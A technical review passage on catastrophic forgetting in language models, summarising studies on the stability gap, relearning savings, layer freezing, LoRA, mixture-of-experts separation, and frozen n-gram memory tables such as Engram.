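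Recall came back without help only after training on invented people. The researchers suggest that this is because an invented name carries no information about its owner's employer or city. A product's name gives some clue to its manufacturer, so the shared shift keeps helping the model choose an answer, and training never reverses it. The two sets of facts also differed in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

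The simplified network also suggests why a little replay can help so much. Replaying 16 of its 128 old facts raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50%, because the replayed examples opposed the shift that all the old facts shared. Their final recall rose only from 54% to 62%. Replay did much less to stop the slow, separate changes to the facts that were not replayed.

### The stability gap

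De Lange and colleagues found the stability gap, the sharp drop and partial recovery described earlier, in image classifiers trained with replay. They attribute the drop to the small gradient from the old examples at the start of a new task. The model already handles those examples well, so the new task largely determines the updates. As loss on the old examples rises, their gradient grows and pulls the weights back. The gap was larger when successive tasks were less alike.

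This explanation cannot account for recovery without replay, because the model then gets no gradient from old examples. The biography experiments and Zhou's experiments with invented facts both show that recovery can still happen without replay.

In *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in larger language models. They trained OpenLlama 3B on 50 billion tokens of medical web text. Its accuracy on medical questions dropped over the first 5 billion tokens, then rose above its starting level. Meanwhile, its perplexity on medical Wikipedia articles fell steadily, so it was getting better at predicting medical text even as its answers to medical questions got worse. Accuracy on common-sense questions also fell and then began to recover.

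They propose that early training damages the general ability to follow instructions, which the model needs to use its medical knowledge. The evidence is indirect. They show that weights in the lower layers initially changed proportionally more than those in the upper layers, but they did not restore the upper layers to see whether accuracy returned. They also selected the medical text from a general web collection, so it probably contained plenty of ordinary English that could help the model recover.

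These accuracy curves do not show that loss on text behaves the same way. Wang and colleagues provide closer evidence. They found that loss on general web text could rise and then fall partway back while models trained on specialist text. The fall could mean that the models regained access to what they had learned earlier, but the specialist text may also have taught them something useful about general web text.

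### A fast loss and a slow one

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) followed forgetting for much longer, using an artificial grammar. Each symbol expands into a pair of symbols, giving 16 tokens after four levels. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions, much as "car" and "automobile" can mean the same thing. The researchers trained a transformer with 12.6 million weights on the whole grammar, then on sequences that used only three of the six expansions.

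The model soon stopped producing the deleted expansions. To test whether it still represented their meaning, the researchers replaced a permitted expansion in its input with an equivalent deleted one and compared the hidden vectors at the position where the model predicts the last token. The vectors stayed almost identical for orders of magnitude more training steps, and during that time the model could still use deleted expansions in its input to predict what came next. Eventually the vectors became less similar and those predictions got worse.

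They checked this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that identifies the underlying symbol from a hidden vector. They fitted the probe only on permitted expansions and tested it on deleted ones, so it could not have learned the deleted expansions during fitting. The probe also remained accurate long after the model had stopped producing the deleted expansions. Prompting would have missed this knowledge, because a prompt full of deleted expansions did not lead the model to write more of them.

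The two kinds of loss depend differently on the learning rate $\eta$. With Adam, each step changes a weight by roughly $\eta$. If the steps all point the same way, the weight moves a distance of about $\eta t$ after $t$ steps. If they point in random directions they partly cancel, and the distance is only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a distance $d$ is therefore

$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^{2}.$$

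Lowering the learning rate tenfold should make a steady change take ten times as long and a random one a hundred times as long. Luo and colleagues tried three learning rates. The time the model took to stop producing deleted expansions scaled as expected for a steady change, and the time its internal vectors took to drift scaled as expected for a random one. They conclude that a consistent push from the new data causes the fast loss of the expansions, while accumulated noise in the updates causes the slow drift.

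By the same formulas, a model trained at a tenth of another's learning rate should accumulate only about a third as much random drift when both have moved equally far in the steady direction. Luo and colleagues also found that pulling the weights back towards their original values delayed or prevented the slow loss, while strong weight decay, which pulls them towards zero, made it start earlier. Neither method changed the fast loss.

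This account of slow erosion differs from the one in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, where the model's answers about old facts drift towards those for the most similar new facts. The grammar experiment only removed options and the biographies added facts, while training on code does both. Luo and colleagues briefly tested a grammar with new rules, but their probe measured how well the model learned those rules and did not show whether it had lost the old ones.

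### Relearning a language

Relearning tests gave similar results. Luo and colleagues took models from different points in the restricted phase, trained them on the full grammar again, and counted the steps until the models produced the deleted expansions at nearly the original rate. Models taken after the fast loss but before the slow one relearned the three higher levels of the grammar much faster than a new model learned them. The model from the latest checkpoint kept this advantage only at the top level. Models from every checkpoint were slower than a new one at the bottom level, because it was very easy to learn from scratch and they first had to undo their bias against it. These results come from a single run.

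Relearning also began to slow while the probe was still almost perfectly accurate. The model was making the deleted expansions less and less probable, and this took longer to reverse even though the information was intact. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that the information was erased.

The researchers' experiment with real languages is closer to training on text and then code, because it measured held-out loss during relearning. They trained a 34-million-parameter model on about 3.3 billion tokens of documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then on English alone. The model stopped writing French within the first 100 steps, or 3.3 million tokens, of English-only training. Until about step 100, its hidden vectors still distinguished French sentences from scrambled versions.

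When a model returned to bilingual text after 100 steps of English, its loss on French recovered almost immediately. After 1,000 steps of English, or about 33 million tokens, it took nearly as long to recover as a model trained only on English took to learn French. The English-only model still learned French faster than a randomly initialised one.

Even a model that had forgotten all its French would show large savings compared with the random model, because it would have learned general skills from English. Most of those savings disappear when the comparison is with the English-only control. The experiment doesn't give a general time limit for recovery, because it used a small model and one English-only run for this language pair, and had no relearning checkpoint between 100 and 1,000 steps.

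### Savings that a control model does not share

*Lost but not erased* reports a lasting advantage from earlier training in speech-recognition models with 109 million parameters. In the main example, the researchers trained a model on German speech and then on French until its original German decoder, the part that writes out the words, did about as well on scrambled audio as on real speech. When they trained the model on German again, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a model previously trained only on French.

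Models trained on English and then French show how much learning any earlier language helps. The German-first models needed 12.8% fewer steps than these English-first models. If the French-only model needed 100 steps, the English-first model would need about 98 and the German-first model about 86, so nearly all of the advantage came from the earlier German.

The traces of German were mainly in the lowest four of the encoder's 12 layers. Exchanging those layers with the French-only model's reduced the relearning advantage more than exchanging higher ones. The lowest layers process sound before the model identifies speech units, so they may have no close counterpart in a model that reads text. The 14% saving need not conflict with the bilingual result, since it could be hard to see in curves that Luo and colleagues describe only as nearly the same.

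Zhou added a stricter control to the experiment with invented facts, which used Qwen2.5-1.5B. One version of the model had learned the correct answer to a question, a second had not, and the new control had learned a wrong answer. After each had trained on about 3,000 other facts, Zhou taught them the correct answer. Over the first 16 updates, the log-odds of the correct answer rose by an average of 0.18 nats more in the first version than in the second. The version that had learned a wrong answer had no such advantage over the second (−0.002 nats), so practice with the question alone did not explain the first version's larger gain.

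These savings stayed at about 0.18 to 0.21 nats from step 50 to step 250 of the intervening training, even as the model's visible advantage on the old facts shrank and then partly returned. How well a model answers a question may therefore be a poor guide to how easily it can relearn the answer. However, the model had only partly forgotten the old facts, which still had an advantage of about 0.4 nats when relearning began. The savings remained after Zhou adjusted for this, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would survive complete forgetting.

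### What this means for text loss after code

No published study seems to have applied these probes and relearning controls to a model trained on ordinary text and then on code. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder on Python with a single style of indentation or string formatting. They measured how the models stopped producing another style of code, and found the same two timescales only in limited cases.

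Some evidence about ordinary text comes from OLMo 2 1B. Fine-tuning on new facts raised the model's loss on a fixed sample of about 33,000 tokens, but removing one direction from each weight update kept that loss close to its original value, so much of the rise was easy to reverse. However, the new data were short statements of fact and the published runs lasted only a few hundred steps, while a long code phase gives slower changes far more time to build up.

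The Korean experiment by Han and colleagues is also consistent with a partial loss of access. Changes to output weights that were barely relevant to Korean caused a good part of the forgetting. Such changes can lower the probability a model gives to an English word while the layers below still represent the sentence well. But freezing these weights prevented damage, so the experiment does not show how much a model could recover after being damaged.

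Training on code may produce a longer-lasting shift than training on the invented people did. A tendency to predict brackets, indentation and variable names stays useful throughout a code phase, so further training is unlikely to reverse it, as with the real products. But the shift towards code may affect prose less than the shift towards new answers affected the biography questions, because a paragraph of English is strong evidence that more English will follow. The old and new biography questions had no such difference in context.

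The bilingual experiment suggests that the timing of a return to text could matter a great deal. Its model lost most of its relearning advantage between 3 million and 33 million tokens of English, while Thérien and colleagues trained on 140 billion tokens of code. Their models were larger and received 30% replay, so the same limit may not apply. For a run on code alone, researchers would need to test relearning from several early checkpoints as well as the last one, and compare each with a code-only model. If they tested only the last checkpoint, they could find that text is slow to relearn and miss that it was easy to recover during the first few hundred steps.

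## Does freezing the lower layers protect earlier text?

Freezing a model's lower layers preserves the information they extract from earlier text, but the model can still get worse at predicting that text because the layers above can change. In one experiment, freezing 11 of a model's 12 layers still left about two-thirds of the forgetting. Freezing works best when text and code use different weights above the frozen layers.

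### Lower part and upper part

Split a transformer at some layer. Let $f$ be everything below the split, including the embedding matrix, and $g$ everything above it, including the output matrix. The scores for the token that follows a text $x$ are then

$$\text{scores}(x) = g(f(x)).$$

If $f$ stays frozen during the code phase, $f(x)$ is the same afterwards for every text $x$. A probe that could read a fact from those vectors before the code phase can still read it. Attaching a saved copy of the old $g$ to $f$ would restore the original model and its text loss. But the current text loss depends on the current $g$, and freezing $f$ does not limit how far that loss can rise.

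In an invented example, $g$ is just an output matrix for two tokens, "the" and "return". The frozen $f$ maps an English context where "the" comes next to the vector (1, 0), and a Python context where "return" comes next to (0.6, 0.8).

| Output matrix | Row for "the" | Row for "return" | Text loss | Code loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on code | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.13 | 1.46 |
| After gradient updates on code | (1.4, −0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
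| A better solution | (2, −1.25) | (0, 1.25) | 0.13 | 0.37 |

Gradient updates on code move both rows along the Python vector. That vector overlaps with the English one, so the English scores change too. The matrix in the last row performs just as well on code but keeps the original English scores, because it differs from the original only in a direction orthogonal to the English vector. Training on code alone can't favour this solution, but replaying some English text during training would.

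Freezing also limits what the model can learn about code. If $f$ maps two Python contexts that need different continuations to nearly the same vector, $g$ can't easily distinguish them. But training takes less compute, because the frozen bottom layers need no gradients and use about a third of the compute they would if trained.

These guarantees require freezing every layer up to the split, because a frozen layer will still produce different outputs if the layers below it have changed.

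### Freezing the bottom layers

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* tested freezing on its invented biographies. After ordinary training on new people, accuracy on the old questions was 11%. Accuracy was 44% when the embeddings and bottom seven layers were frozen and training stopped once accuracy on the new people passed 99%. Replaying 20% of the old data gave 77%. Freezing eight layers gave 42% with the early stop and 40% without it, so training the upper layers after the model had learned the new answers caused it to forget more old ones.

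The researchers justify freezing with a simplified network of $L$ linear layers, each of which adds its output to its input. If the original weights in each layer have a size of at most $\delta$ and training changes them by at most $\epsilon$, the final output for an input $X$ moves by at most about

$$L\,\epsilon\,(1+\delta)^{L-1}\lVert X\rVert .$$

Freezing $n$ layers reduces the first factor from $L$ to $L-n$. The bound would shrink by the same amount whichever layers were frozen. The case for freezing the bottom ones is that the researchers measured the largest difference between the earlier training and the later updates on new people in those layers.

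They then tested freezing in four more realistic settings. One was the earlier test with a chat model and harmful requests. In the other three, a model learned a sequence of eight instruction tasks, ten sets of edited facts, or ten sets of questions about concepts. The figures are percentages at the end of training, and the last column gives the best result when freezing began only after the first task.

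| Setting | No freezing | Bottom 3 layers | Bottom 6 layers | Freezing after the first task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests obeyed (lower is better) | 99.8 | 79.6 | 1.2 | not tested |
| Average score on instruction tasks | 47.4 | 53.2 | 51.9 | 50.3 (3 layers) |
| Edited facts recalled | 62.5 | 53.8 | 51.5 | 70.9 (1 layer) |
| Concept questions recalled | 36.0 | 33.7 | 30.3 | 42.2 (2 layers) |

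Freezing three or six layers from the start helped with the chat model and the instruction tasks but made the model worse at retaining facts. With the edited facts, every version learned each new set almost perfectly, so the lower final scores with freezing reflect more forgetting. After the second set, recall of the first was 82% without freezing and 41% with six frozen layers. The unfrozen layers may have had to change more to store the same facts. In the concept experiment, freezing hurt learning. Just after the first set, the model answered 25% of reworded questions correctly without freezing and about 10% with three frozen layers.

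The researchers conclude that freezing more layers helps when the new tasks resemble what the model already does, and that freezing fewer is better when the model is learning new facts in an unfamiliar format. Training on a large code corpus involves unfamiliar formats and much new information, so it probably calls for freezing fewer layers.

The results also varied widely among the instruction tasks. Freezing six layers raised the score on one arithmetic task from 27% to 70%, and without that task the average would have fallen. On a finance task, the ordinary model's score dropped to zero while it learned science questions, then rose to 62% during the next task. Freezing six layers kept the finance score between 55% and 57% throughout this period, but the final score was 55%, slightly below the ordinary model's 56%.

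One of the eight tasks was completing Python code. While the ordinary model learned it, scores on the three earlier tasks changed by 4 to 8 points, and two of those scores rose. With six layers frozen, all three scores changed by less than half a point.

The researchers also fine-tuned three chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on about 110,000 programming exercises. Average accuracy on five general benchmarks rose in all three, so freezing had no overall forgetting to prevent. One published average for the original Mistral model is too high, which makes its accuracy appear to fall after fine-tuning. Freezing the bottom layer raised the average by another 0.3 points and did not reduce scores on programming problems.

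Fine-tuning on mathematics did more damage, and freezing one layer prevented over 40% of it in two models. In Mistral, average accuracy fell from 72.0% to 57.4% without freezing and to 64.0% with it. But much of this damage may have been to the format of the answers. At a higher learning rate, Llama 3 scored only 9% on a set of yes-or-no questions, far below chance.

### Freezing over 95% of the weights

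Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, froze much larger parts of BERT, an older 12-layer model that reads text in both directions. BERT learned four English classification tasks in turn: whether one sentence implies another, whether two sentences are paraphrases, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether a film review is positive. Pandey measured forgetting as the average fall in accuracy on the first three tasks after the model had learned them.

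| Frozen | Share of weights frozen | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 19.9 |
| Bottom 10 layers | 86.5% | 14.8 |
| Bottom 11 layers | 93.0% | 13.2 |
| Bottom 11 layers and the top layer's attention weights | 95.1% | 5.2 |
| All 12 layers | 99.5% | 3.1 |

The first figure comes from a separate set of runs with different random seeds, so comparisons with it are approximate. Freezing the attention weights in the top layer sharply reduced forgetting. Pandey describes this as a drop that occurs once more than about 95% of the weights are frozen, but freezing a different 2% of the model might have had much less effect. Even with all 12 layers frozen, the small output layers above them caused some forgetting, as expected from the argument about $f$ and $g$.

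Some of the drop may also be because the heavily frozen models learned less. Pandey doesn't report their accuracy, but the study's main comparison, between full fine-tuning and LoRA, suggests why it matters. Full fine-tuning had 19.9 points of forgetting and a final accuracy of 64.5%, while LoRA had only 0.6 points of forgetting and a final accuracy of 59.5%. Adding back the forgetting on the first three tasks gives an average accuracy just after learning each task of about 79% for full fine-tuning and about 60% for LoRA.

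A model that always gave the more common answer would also score about 60% on these four tasks. The LoRA models therefore seem to have learned almost nothing that they could forget. Pandey used the same learning rate for both methods, although LoRA usually needs a higher one. In a sequence of six tasks, LoRA lost 36 to 38 points on paraphrases, which is about what a model would lose by switching from always answering "yes" to always answering "no".

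### Are the lowest layers the best ones to protect?

In *Specializing Without Forgetting*, Ahuja and Blevins (2026) compared layers directly, using new languages instead of code. They trained Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, on 25 billion tokens in 32 languages. Its accuracy on reading-comprehension questions in those languages fell from 69.9% to 60.2%, even though it improved at predicting text in them. They then restored six neighbouring layers at a time to their original weights and kept the trained weights everywhere else.

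| Layers restored (0 is the lowest) | Change in comprehension (points) | Change in translation score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | +2.2 | +0.3 |
| 5 to 10 | +4.1 | +0.8 |
| 10 to 15 | +5.9 | −3.5 |
| 27 to 32 | +0.4 | −18.5 |

The translation score measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a reference. Restoring the lowest six layers recovered less than half as much comprehension as restoring layers 10 to 15, but restoring layers 10 to 15 harmed translation. Restoring layers to help one ability may therefore harm another. None of these results directly measures loss on earlier text.

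Ahuja and Blevins next trained a separate model on each of five language families and compared three ways of protecting layers 10 to 15. They froze the layers during training, restored them afterwards, or used L2 regularization, which adds a penalty for moving away from the original weights:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\sum_{l}\lVert\theta_l-\theta_l^{0}\rVert^{2}.$$

Here $\theta_l$ holds the weights of a protected layer $l$, $\theta_l^0$ its original weights, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty.

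| Method | Comprehension accuracy | Perplexity on the new languages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.9% | 10.19 |
| No protection | 69.6% | 7.30 |
| Frozen layers | 71.1% | 7.56 |
| L2 regularization | 71.3% | 7.58 |
| Layers restored afterwards | 71.2% | 7.62 |

The three methods were about equally good. Each saved about 1.5 points of comprehension but gave up roughly a tenth of the improvement in loss on the new languages. The test was fairly easy, since the separate models had lost only 0.3 points without protection.

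A harder test used 22 related languages that were absent from the new training data. Freezing the middle layers improved comprehension by about a point compared with leaving them unfrozen, but comprehension remained below the original model's level in every family. Perplexity on these languages generally stayed above the original model's even with freezing. Gemma's full list of training languages is not public, but it was probably trained on many of these, so the higher perplexity is the closest result here to a rise in loss on earlier text.

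For translation, restoring layers after training worked better than freezing them during training. The average score was 44.1 with no protection, 43.1 with layers 5 to 10 frozen and 45.2 with the same layers restored afterwards. When some layers are frozen, the others may change in ways they otherwise would not.

Training can also freeze selected weights throughout the model instead of whole layers. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* uses a small sample of old data to estimate which columns of each weight matrix matter most to the model's earlier abilities, then freezes those columns. After training on a new language, performance on tasks in the original language fell by an average of 3.4% in models with 7 billion parameters and 2.8% in models with 13 billion. This method can protect parts of both $f$ and $g$, but it requires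 some text that represents what the model should retain.

### Adding new weights to a frozen model

A completely frozen model cannot learn code, but developers can add new weights and train only those. LoRA does this by adding the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, to a frozen matrix $W$, so that its output for an input $x$ becomes

$$Wx + BAx .$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, and $B$ and $A$ have rank 8, the new matrices together contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many as $W$.

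*LLaMA Pro* (2024) inserted eight new blocks among the 32 in Llama 2 7B and trained only the new ones on code and mathematics. Each new block was a copy of an existing one with its output matrices set to zero, so at first it passed its input on unchanged.

With either method, removing the new weights restores the original model and its text loss. But while the new weights are in place, they can change the vectors in the lower layers as well as the upper ones, so neither method keeps $f(x)$ fixed. To get both the new coding ability and the old text loss, a developer would have to turn the new weights on for code and off for text, which is hard when a document mixes the two.

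In 2024, both methods looked promising for code. *LLaMA Pro* (2024) reported that its model improved at programming and mathematics with little loss of general ability. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) trained Llama 2 on code and mathematics, and found that LoRA usually learned less than full fine-tuning but retained more of the model's other abilities. Full fine-tuning made weight changes with a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings allow, which may explain why LoRA learned less.

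Later evidence for LoRA is less favourable. Marek and colleagues found it worse than standard fine-tuning at both learning mathematics and retaining web text. In translation, *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that training only a small number of weights gave no clear advantage in retention. The number of trainable weights is therefore a poor guide to how much a model will forget, since a small change in the wrong direction can alter every prediction.

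### Separate upper layers for text and code

In some networks, the lower part causes all the forgetting. Chu, Pai and Ma (2026), in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, analysed a simplified mixture-of-experts model in which every kind of text passes through a shared matrix $V$ and then goes to experts reserved for that kind. If $m$ is a summary of the context and $G_{\text{text}}$ describes what the text experts do, the prediction for text is

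$$G_{\text{text}}\,V\,m .$$

Training on code changes the code experts and $V$. The text experts stay the same, but they now receive different inputs. If $V$ has changed by $\Delta V$, forgetting is the average of

$$\lVert G_{\text{text}}\,\Delta V\,m\rVert^{2}.$$

Early in training, $\Delta V$ grows in proportion to time, so forgetting grows with the square of time. The amount of forgetting depends on how much the code experts and the text experts read from the same directions in the context. If those directions don't overlap, this early forgetting doesn't occur.

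Freezing $V$ would completely prevent forgetting on text. In this model, it would not reduce what the network can represent, because the experts can compensate for a fixed $V$. BERT behaved differently because its tasks also shared the top layers. A frozen $f$ fully protects text only if training on code also leaves the text part of $g$ unchanged.

The analysis assumes that the network is given the type of text it is processing, and it uses linear layers and squared error instead of the usual language-model loss. Chu and colleagues also built a real model, Nestor, with eight columns that each have their own attention weights and experts. A router sends each token to some of the columns. They compared Nestor with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model of about the same size and with a dense model that started from a similar text loss.

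Copies of each model were trained on half a billion tokens of books, mathematics, code or German, without replay. The three models learned the new domains about equally well. Compared with the ordinary mixture-of-experts model, Nestor forgot 3% less web text and the dense model forgot 21% more, averaged over the four domains. When web text made up 25% of the training data, forgetting fell by about 70% in all three models, but they improved about 6% less on the new domain.

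Nestor's advantage over the ordinary mixture-of-experts model was small compared with the complete protection in the theory. But its columns are far from separate, since a token uses three of the eight in the first block and all eight in the last, and all tokens share the output matrix. The researchers froze the routers in both sparse models, but changes in the vectors reaching those routers could still send text to different experts, as may have happened in the early layers of the models that Thérien and colleagues trained.

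### CMP, a predictor with fixed lower stages

Atmuri and colleagues built Cognitive Memory Primitive (CMP), a model whose lower stages never train. CMP predicts one byte at a time. It assigns one random vector to the previous byte and another to the current byte, multiplies them entry by entry, and keeps only 64 of the 1,024 resulting numbers. It then uses more fixed random matrices to combine neighbouring results into descriptions of slightly longer stretches of text.

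These lower stages cannot forget, but they have also learned nothing about English or Python. The parts above them change. CMP stores some of its recent vectors in two small memories, learns to predict the finer vectors from the coarser ones, and adds everything together in an output layer that scores the 256 possible bytes. The output layer learns from its own errors and sends no gradients to the stages below.

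CMP also slows down its own learning. After each domain, it measures how far each output matrix has moved on average and adds that distance to a running total, $I$. It then multiplies all later updates to the matrix by

$$\frac{1}{1+5I}.$$

Updates are half their normal size when $I$ is 0.2 and a sixth when $I$ is 1. Each matrix has only one total, so this slows learning throughout the matrix instead of protecting the particular weights that matter to an earlier domain. In effect, the matrix's learning rate falls as the model sees more domains.

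The researchers compared CMP with a transformer of about the same size, 6.5 million parameters, that used elastic weight consolidation (EWC). This method lets unimportant weights move freely and penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier data:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2 .$$

$\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ after the earlier training, and $F_i$ estimates that weight's importance from the average squared gradient of the log-probability the model gives the earlier data. The researchers used an online version that keeps one running estimate of importance for all earlier domains.

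Both models trained on Wikipedia, the source code of Python, Shakespeare, the King James Bible and Reuters news, in that order and without replay. Forgetting, measured as backward transfer (the rise in bits per byte), was +0.148 for CMP and +2.246 for the transformer with EWC, so CMP forgot about one-fifteenth as much. Without EWC, the transformer's figure was about +2.8. These figures are averages over all the earlier domains, so they don't show how training on the Python source code alone affected predictions of Wikipedia.

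After discarding the overfitted transformer run, the researchers gave both models 3.8 million bytes per domain instead of 150,000. This made the comparison much fairer and also helped CMP, whose backward transfer had been +0.24 on the smaller dataset with 15 domains.

On the smaller dataset, backward transfer varied with domain order, from +0.235 in the original order to +0.444 in reverse. The +0.235 figure matches one of the 15-domain results to four decimal places, which would be a surprising coincidence. If the researchers copied it by mistake, the effect of order could be larger or smaller than it appears. Even +0.444 is about a fifth of the transformer's figure, although the researchers tried only three of the 120 possible orders.

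### Did CMP forget less because it learned less?

CMP is a poor predictor. After training on a single domain, its loss was 3.1 to 3.27 bits per byte, and the researchers acknowledge that a properly trained transformer of the same size does much better.

In the runs with 15 domains, CMP beat a simple table of byte pairs by 0.41 to 1.22 bits just after learning each domain, then lost an average of 0.24 bits. On that rough comparison, it lost roughly a fifth to three-fifths of what it had learned beyond the table, which is much less impressive than the raw figure for backward transfer.

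However, CMP's limited learning probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Adding its average forgetting of 0.148 bits to its single-domain losses gives a final loss of about 3.3 to 3.4 bits per byte on earlier domains. The transformer with EWC would have ended with a higher loss unless it had first reached about 1.1 bits per byte, which is unlikely for such a small model trained on so little text. CMP therefore probably predicted the earlier domains better than the transformer by the end of the sequence, even though it had predicted them worse at first.

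The comparison doesn't show how much of this was due to the fixed lower stages, because CMP also differed from the transformer in its memories, learning rule and falling learning rate. The only published comparison of CMP with and without the falling rate used images of handwritten digits, and the falling rate made no difference beyond noise. A more informative test would train a second CMP with adjustable lower stages and compare the two at the same loss on Python code.

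## What does a fixed memory table retain?

A frozen memory table keeps all its vectors, but the model can still change how it uses them. Unlike CMP's fixed stages, which had learned nothing about text, a memory table can be trained on text first and then frozen while the rest of the model trains on code. Some large models now include such tables, and in DeepSeek's models they hold much of the factual knowledge. Nobody seems to have tested whether freezing a table's contents reduces forgetting of text after training on code.

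### From tokens to rows

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters in its main network and another 51 billion in a table of n-grams, here runs of two or three tokens. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) gives the table's size as 320,001,536 rows of 160 numbers each. At every token, the model reads 16 rows, eight that depend on the last two tokens and eight that depend on the last three.

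Qwen's vocabulary has about 250,000 tokens, so there are over 60 billion possible token pairs, far too many for each to have its own row. A hash function instead uses simple arithmetic to turn any n-gram into a row number. Much of Qwen's design comes from Engram, a memory module that DeepSeek researchers introduced early in 2026 in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues). Engram's hash multiplies each token's ID number by a constant, combines the products with the bitwise operation exclusive or (XOR), and uses the result to pick a row.

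In a toy version with 11 rows and multipliers of 5 and 3, tokens 12 and 7 give 60 XOR 21, which is 41. Dividing 41 by 11 leaves a remainder of 8, so the model reads row 8. The same tokens in reverse order lead to row 7. Tokens 9 and 6 also lead to row 8, so they collide with tokens 12 and 7, and the two pairs have to share one vector. Using several hash functions reduces this problem. For example, a second function with the multipliers swapped sends the two pairs to rows 7 and 5. Two n-grams that collide under one hash function will almost never collide under all eight.

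The next table tracks two words across the phrase "here is the key to a good holiday", the Python line `return max(words, key=len)` and the comment `# choose a good split`. Each word and punctuation mark counts as one token.

| Current token | Last two tokens | Last three tokens |
|---|---|---|
| "key" in the phrase | the key | is the key |
| "key" in the Python line | , key | words , key |
| "good" in the phrase | a good | to a good |
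| "good" in the comment | a good | choose a good |

Apart from collisions, "key" retrieves different rows in prose and in Python because different tokens come before it. For "good", the last two tokens retrieve the same eight rows in the phrase and in the comment, but the last three tokens retrieve a different eight in each. Most Python syntax therefore uses different rows from prose, but comments share many rows with ordinary English.

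### How the model uses the rows

The model joins the 16 rows into one vector $e$ of 2,560 numbers. Two learned matrices turn $e$ into a value $v$, which is what the model may add to its hidden state, and a key $k$, which it uses to decide how much to add. Simplified from the equations that Wu (2026) gives in *Delta N-gram*, the calculation is

$$v = W_V e,\qquad k = W_K e,\qquad g = \sigma\!\left(\varphi\!\left(\frac{N(k)\cdot N(h)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\right),\qquad h \leftarrow h + g\,v .$$

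Here $h$ is the hidden state after the first layer and $d$ is its length. $N$ rescales a vector to a standard size, $\varphi$ takes the square root of a number's size and keeps its sign, and $\sigma$ converts the result to the gate $g$, a number between 0 and 1. The model adds most of $v$ when the key and the hidden state point in similar directions, and little of it when they point in opposite directions.

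Qwen has four parallel hidden states, each with its own gate. It also uses a short convolution, a weighted sum over nearby positions, to mix in gated vectors from a few tokens earlier. The result enters the network just before the second layer's own processing. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that the table worked about as well at several other depths. The team chose the second layer because the computer can fetch the table's rows from slower memory while the first layer runs.

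The gate lets the same row have very different effects depending on the surrounding text. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined a row for "a good" in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has Engram tables at its second and fifteenth blocks. In the fifteenth, the sum of the squared gates was 57 times higher in "key to a good holiday" than in "there is a good and clear reason", which corresponds to gates about 7.5 times as large.

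### Fixed addressing and frozen contents

With fixed addressing, the same tokens always lead to the same rows, but training can still change the values in those rows. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a table of this kind, in which each training step uses gradients to update the rows.

In *Delta N-gram*, Wu freezes Qwen's original table and writes new information to a separate patch, which the model adds to the original rows as it reads them. Clearing the patch restores the original model exactly, because no other weights have changed.

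If the table's addressing is fixed and its contents are frozen, "a good" retrieves the same vectors before and after training on code, so the table itself loses nothing. But training on code can change $W_K$, $W_V$, the convolution and the first layer. Suppose the number inside $\varphi$ is 2 for some English phrase, which gives a gate of 0.80. If training on code changes that number to −2, the gate falls to 0.20, and the model adds only a quarter as much of the same stored vector.

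To keep the table's contribution to text exactly the same, researchers would also have to freeze $W_K$, $W_V$, the convolution and everything that helps to produce $h$. In Qwen's model, $h$ depends only on the token embeddings and the first layer. For the table in DeepSeek's fifteenth block, it depends on all 14 blocks below. Even with all of these frozen, training could change how the layers above the table use its output. Freezing lower layers has the same limit.

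A frozen table could also become a poor match for a model that keeps training. *TF-Engram* (2026) points out that conventional tables train together with their model and often work only with that model. Wu's experiments with a 0.6-billion-parameter model hint at this problem. Wu trained a small network to write useful vectors into the base model's table, then moved the network to a version of the model that had been trained further, where it kept only about a fifth of its benefit. This evidence is indirect because the network also took its input from the model, so that input had changed as well as the table.

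### What Engram's table stores

Cheng and colleagues trained two mixture-of-experts models, each with 26.7 billion parameters, on the same 262 billion tokens. One model had 5.7 billion of its parameters in Engram tables instead of experts. Its held-out loss was slightly lower, at 1.622 nats per token against 1.634 for the other model.

The researchers then switched off the tables' output in the finished model. On tests of factual knowledge, the model kept 29% to 44% of its original score. On reading comprehension, where the passage contains the information needed to answer, it kept 81% to 93%. The gates opened most at the ends of names such as "Alexander the Great" and set phrases such as "by the way". They conclude that the tables are the model's main store of facts, and that the model relies mainly on the rest of the network to understand a passage.

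Later evidence from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash supports this. Chen and colleagues set all rows of its memory table to zero and tested it on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people, places and works. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to about 15.6%, but the wrong answers were still well formed.

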